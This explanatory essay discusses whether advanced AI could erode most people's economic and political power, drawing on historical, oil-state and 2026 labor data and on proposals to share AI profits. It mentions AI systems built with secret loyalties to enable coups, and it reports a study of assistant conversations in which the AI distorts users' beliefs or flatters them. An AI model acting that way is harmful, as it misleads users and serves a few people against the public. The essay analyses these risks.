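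Kulveit also doubts that money or formal office guarantees real power. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who no longer decides how to spend them. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are. Choosing what to watch and read doesn't give wealthy people control over culture, because culture shapes what they choose.

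The example of the king is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, English kings first lost power by force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and after the French Revolution British kings had good reason to give way peacefully. This resembles a violent takeover followed by surrender more than gradual disempowerment. The example of Musk shows that people with little money can influence someone very rich, but Musk has kept his fortune and his companies.

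Davidson also asked why state protection of property would matter more than it does today. A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that someone who loses her savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If people had no wages to fall back on, a single expropriation could harm them permanently.

Davidson seems right that the paper doesn't explain how well-advised leaders would all lose control. In the scenario he constructed himself, people come to prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling models that give accurate but unwelcome answers, and rival countries can't check each other's promises. He found it more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Most people would lose their influence whether it passed to machines or to a few dozen humans, so the dispute matters less for them than it seems to.

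His argument about time has a similar limit. The process may be slow enough for people to notice, but their ability to stop it shrinks as it goes on. Voters might not fully understand the danger until strikes and tax revolts had stopped working.

### Democracy without workers

Trammell and Patel argue that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being "necessary for production". AI may spread the ability to destroy even as it ends the need for workers, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. They are responding to the claim that democracy can't outlast the need for labor. On that view, industrialization spread democracy by giving economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize, so political power will disappear when the economic power does.

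They think societies could deliberately keep enough power in many hands for people to demand a say in the laws, though they don't recommend government by blackmail. They compare this to exercise, which used to be a by-product of physical work. When office jobs replaced that work, people who wanted to stay fit had to start going to the gym. Spreading the ownership of capital would be one way to deliberately preserve people's political power, which is part of their case for taxing capital itself as well as the income from it.

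Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work and voters tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than earnings. Keeping democracy would be harder. They acknowledge that a state with robot soldiers and constant surveillance could suppress a revolt without popular support. Such a state could also disarm citizens who had the means to do damage. Trammell told Patel in 2026 that if an AI-run political system became much more efficient than the alternatives, it would probably tend to outcompete them. Their argument shows that democracy without workers is possible, but preserving it would take deliberate effort.

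A small group might also seize power before a slow decline was complete. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. Past coups needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Developers could also build secret loyalties into AI systems that an army later used. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

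Some humans could gain enormous power while nearly everyone else loses theirs, even if the AI does exactly what the people who control it ask. Shulman is optimistic about incomes but makes an exception for regimes where this happens. A dictator who needs no human soldiers, police or taxpayers has fewer practical reasons not to steal, torture or murder. How well people are protected might depend on whether the automated police obey one ruler, a parliament or a wider electorate. Whoever sets that up first could make it very hard to change. Shulman thinks the right to emigrate would provide considerable protection, since even a callous ruler might lose little by letting people leave for a rich country willing to take them.

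## Evidence from history, today's economy and plans to share the gains

No economy has ever run without workers, so history provides only partial tests of these arguments. In Britain's Industrial Revolution, for example, machines raised output for decades before most workers saw much benefit. Oil states are another partial match because their rulers can fund the government without taxing anyone's work.

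### Britain's long wait for higher wages

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose only 12 percent. Labor's share of income fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th. But between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent, and by the end of the century labor's share had returned to its late-18th-century level.

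Allen's explanation is purely economic. The new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and the people who earned those profits saved enough to build more mills and railways. By about 1850 there was as much capital as the technology required, and from then on wages grew with productivity. More capital raises labor's share only if capital and labor are gross complements, like the taxis and drivers in the earlier example.

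Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, give politics a larger role. They follow the handloom weavers, who made cloth at home. When machines took over spinning in the late 18th century, cheap yarn brought the weavers plenty of well-paid work. Then factories adopted power looms, and the weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The weavers could do little because fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, the law kept workers from bargaining together, and the authorities used force against protest, as when they broke up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester in 1819. Acemoglu and Johnson think workers gained after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and because workers won voting rights and stronger unions.

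The order of events favors Allen's account of how the rise in wages began. By his figures, real wages were already growing by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, but Parliament gave many working men in the towns the vote only in 1867 and secured the legal status of unions only in 1871. Political power may have kept wages rising, but it can hardly have started the rise. British workers became economically valuable before they gained political power, which should worry anyone who hopes workers could do without economic importance.

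Some historians doubt that labor's share fell much. Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, finds with newer data that it changed little. Wages kept up with productivity when he measured them against the prices of what workers produced, but lagged when he used the prices of what workers bought. A worker who spends her wage on bread is no better off if it buys twice as much cloth but no more bread. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of labor-saving technology badly hurting labor's share "must look elsewhere".

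On any of these accounts, employers still needed people. Britain had no mass unemployment in the early 19th century, and expanding industries took on workers who left farming. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labor, but he changed his mind within two years. In an 1821 letter he wrote that if machines could do all the work, nobody would demand labor at all. The Industrial Revolution can't show what would happen then, but it does suggest that politics may be too slow to help. British workers needed decades to win votes and unions, while at the 15 percent annual growth of the most extreme 2030 scenario, output would rise by 46 percent in under three years.

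### The intelligence curse

A rentier state gets its revenue from sources such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put every government in that position. A government funded by income tax gains financially from keeping its people healthy and educated, but one funded by oil gains much less. If machines produced nearly everything, government revenue would come from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and employers would have no reason to train or pay anyone.

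Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be worse than the one that afflicts oil states. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and even an oil state needs people to run its wells, ministries and army.

The evidence for the original resource curse is fairly good. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Oil is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

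Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagree. They point out that oil countries may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil that make them less democratic. So they followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and asked whether it became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on natural resources. They found no such link, and in many tests resources seemed to help democracy.

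Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data but let the effect of oil change over time. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries did. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in most oil-exporting developing countries took over the industry. Before that, a handful of international companies had kept most of the profits. This seems to settle much of the dispute, since the long-run average combines a long period without an oil curse and a short period with one.

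The explanation matters for AI because private companies would receive most of the income at first. Oil seems to have done little political harm while foreign companies kept the money, but governments then still had working citizens to tax. A government whose citizens earned no wages would have to depend on taxes from AI companies and other owners of capital, which would make it much more like the oil states after 1980.

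These studies mainly concern whether dictatorships survive, so they provide less evidence about what would happen to an established democracy. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

Dictatorships with similar resources have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Rulers would have less reason to share if automated police and surveillance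 made revolts easy to suppress.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway saves its oil income in a state fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 per citizen. At a return of 3 percent a year, that provides about $9,000 per person for public spending. Norwegians own the fund only through their government, and they receive no checks from it and have no shares to sell. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. Its government still gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, so most of its budget depends on workers and ordinary businesses. *The Intelligence Curse* also uses Congo as an example, and one reader soundly objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference, a problem with most comparisons between two countries.

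Alaska saves at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but doesn't guarantee a dividend. If a popular payment can be cut this easily where voters have jobs and the government needs them, people with no other income would want much stronger protection.

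### Wages and jobs in 2026

American workers received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In early 2000 they received 63.9 percent, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). By another measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). On that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

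AI can't explain most of this decline, which began decades ago. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. Workers also aren't getting poorer on average. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If both rates lasted 20 years, and consumer prices rose as fast as the prices of what firms sell, the labor share would fall to about 43 percent while hourly pay rose by 22 percent. But a single year is a poor guide, since an earlier Bureau release showed real hourly pay falling by 0.1 percent over the year to the second quarter.

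Early studies of the jobs most exposed to AI have produced mixed results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Both studies predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they can't rule out larger effects now.

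### Influence in private conversations

Influence is harder to measure than pay, and the largest attempt so far concerns people's private decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace her moral judgment with the AI's, or lead her to hand over personal decisions. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one graded the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

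Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. About 0.048 percent of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018 percent showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some people sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written and later regretted it. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

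Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data come from conversations that users chose to rate, so a change in who was rating them could explain the trend. Users also rated the riskier conversations higher than average. That fits the first step in Davidson's scenario, in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them.

The rates are rough. The graders came within one step of human judgments more than 95 percent of the time, but a few wrong grades can greatly change the count of an event that happens less than once in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted actual harm, because they saw each conversation in isolation and would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later. They also measured something different from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A person could have accurate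 beliefs and make every decision herself, yet have no effect on what her government does.

### Which numbers would move first

The growth economists and Kulveit both expect labor's share of income to fall, so a fall doesn't show which of them is right. If the economists are right about explosive growth, productivity should accelerate first. It hasn't accelerated yet, and its current growth of 2.1 percent a year is ordinary.

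If Drago and Laine are right, governments' sources of revenue should change before their treatment of citizens does. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 75 percent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia. A rich democracy that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would be moving towards Saudi Arabia's situation. Observers could then check whether it cut schools and benefits that voters wanted to keep.

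People's living standards might be the last thing to fall, so several good years for household income would be only weak evidence against Kulveit.

### Plans to share the gains

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for instance more than 1 percent of world output (over $1 trillion today). Companies might agree to this early, because the promise costs them little while such profits look unlikely. But by the time a company owed the money, it would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and someone would have to enforce the contract against it.

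The people who run AI companies mostly favor taxes and public payments. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021, funded by a yearly tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and private land. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that governments could take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that work would become optional and everyone would receive a "universal high income", a more generous version of a basic income, which pays everyone regularly whether or not they work.

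| Plan | Who pays | Who could cancel it | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with enormous profits | A company that broke its contract, if no court enforced it | Whatever the donations fund |
| American Equity Fund | Large companies and landowners | The legislature | Cash and company shares |
| Amodei's revenue tax | AI companies | The legislature | Payments or services |
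| Universal high income | The state | The legislature | Payments |
| Public fund like Norway's | The state, from resource or AI revenue | The legislature | Collective ownership and public services |
| Ordinary basic income | Taxpayers | The legislature | Payments |

Noreena Hertz, who leads research on AI at the UCL Policy Lab, objects that the AI leaders' plans would share the income but leave the chips, models and platforms with a tiny elite. This is true of Musk's plan but less true of Altman's, in which companies would pay their tax in shares and every adult would receive some of them. If companies issued new shares for this each year, the original owners' stake would fall to about 60 percent after 20 years, and the public would hold the rest if people kept their shares. But people might sell them. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, many sold them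 cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

Hertz also asks who would pay people in countries without a leading AI company. Money from a national tax wouldn't reach them. She suggests an international fund, paid for by a levy on the largest AI and cloud companies, but admits it would be politically difficult.

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes people dependent on a state that no longer depends on them, and this objection applies to all of these plans. Retirees already live on such payments, and governments rarely take their pensions away, but retirees have allies among workers, who expect to need pensions themselves and whose taxes the government needs. After full automation, nobody would have that kind of leverage. Owning shares is somewhat safer than receiving a payment, because a government can cut a payment just by changing its budget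 but would have to break property law to take people's shares. However, property law can end up protecting only some owners, as the settlers in North America showed.

Economists and AI researchers proposed a different approach in an open letter in July 2026. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that more than 200 people signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The four-sentence letter doesn't include a payment plan or specify who should bear the cost. The signatories want leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", much as Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks helped British workers. This would avoid the dependence problem, because people whose work is still needed keep their bargaining power. It works only while people can do some things better or more cheaply than machines. But it could give people more time to demand lasting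 ownership, and they are in a better position to do so while they can still strike and their taxes still matter than after they have lost their jobs.
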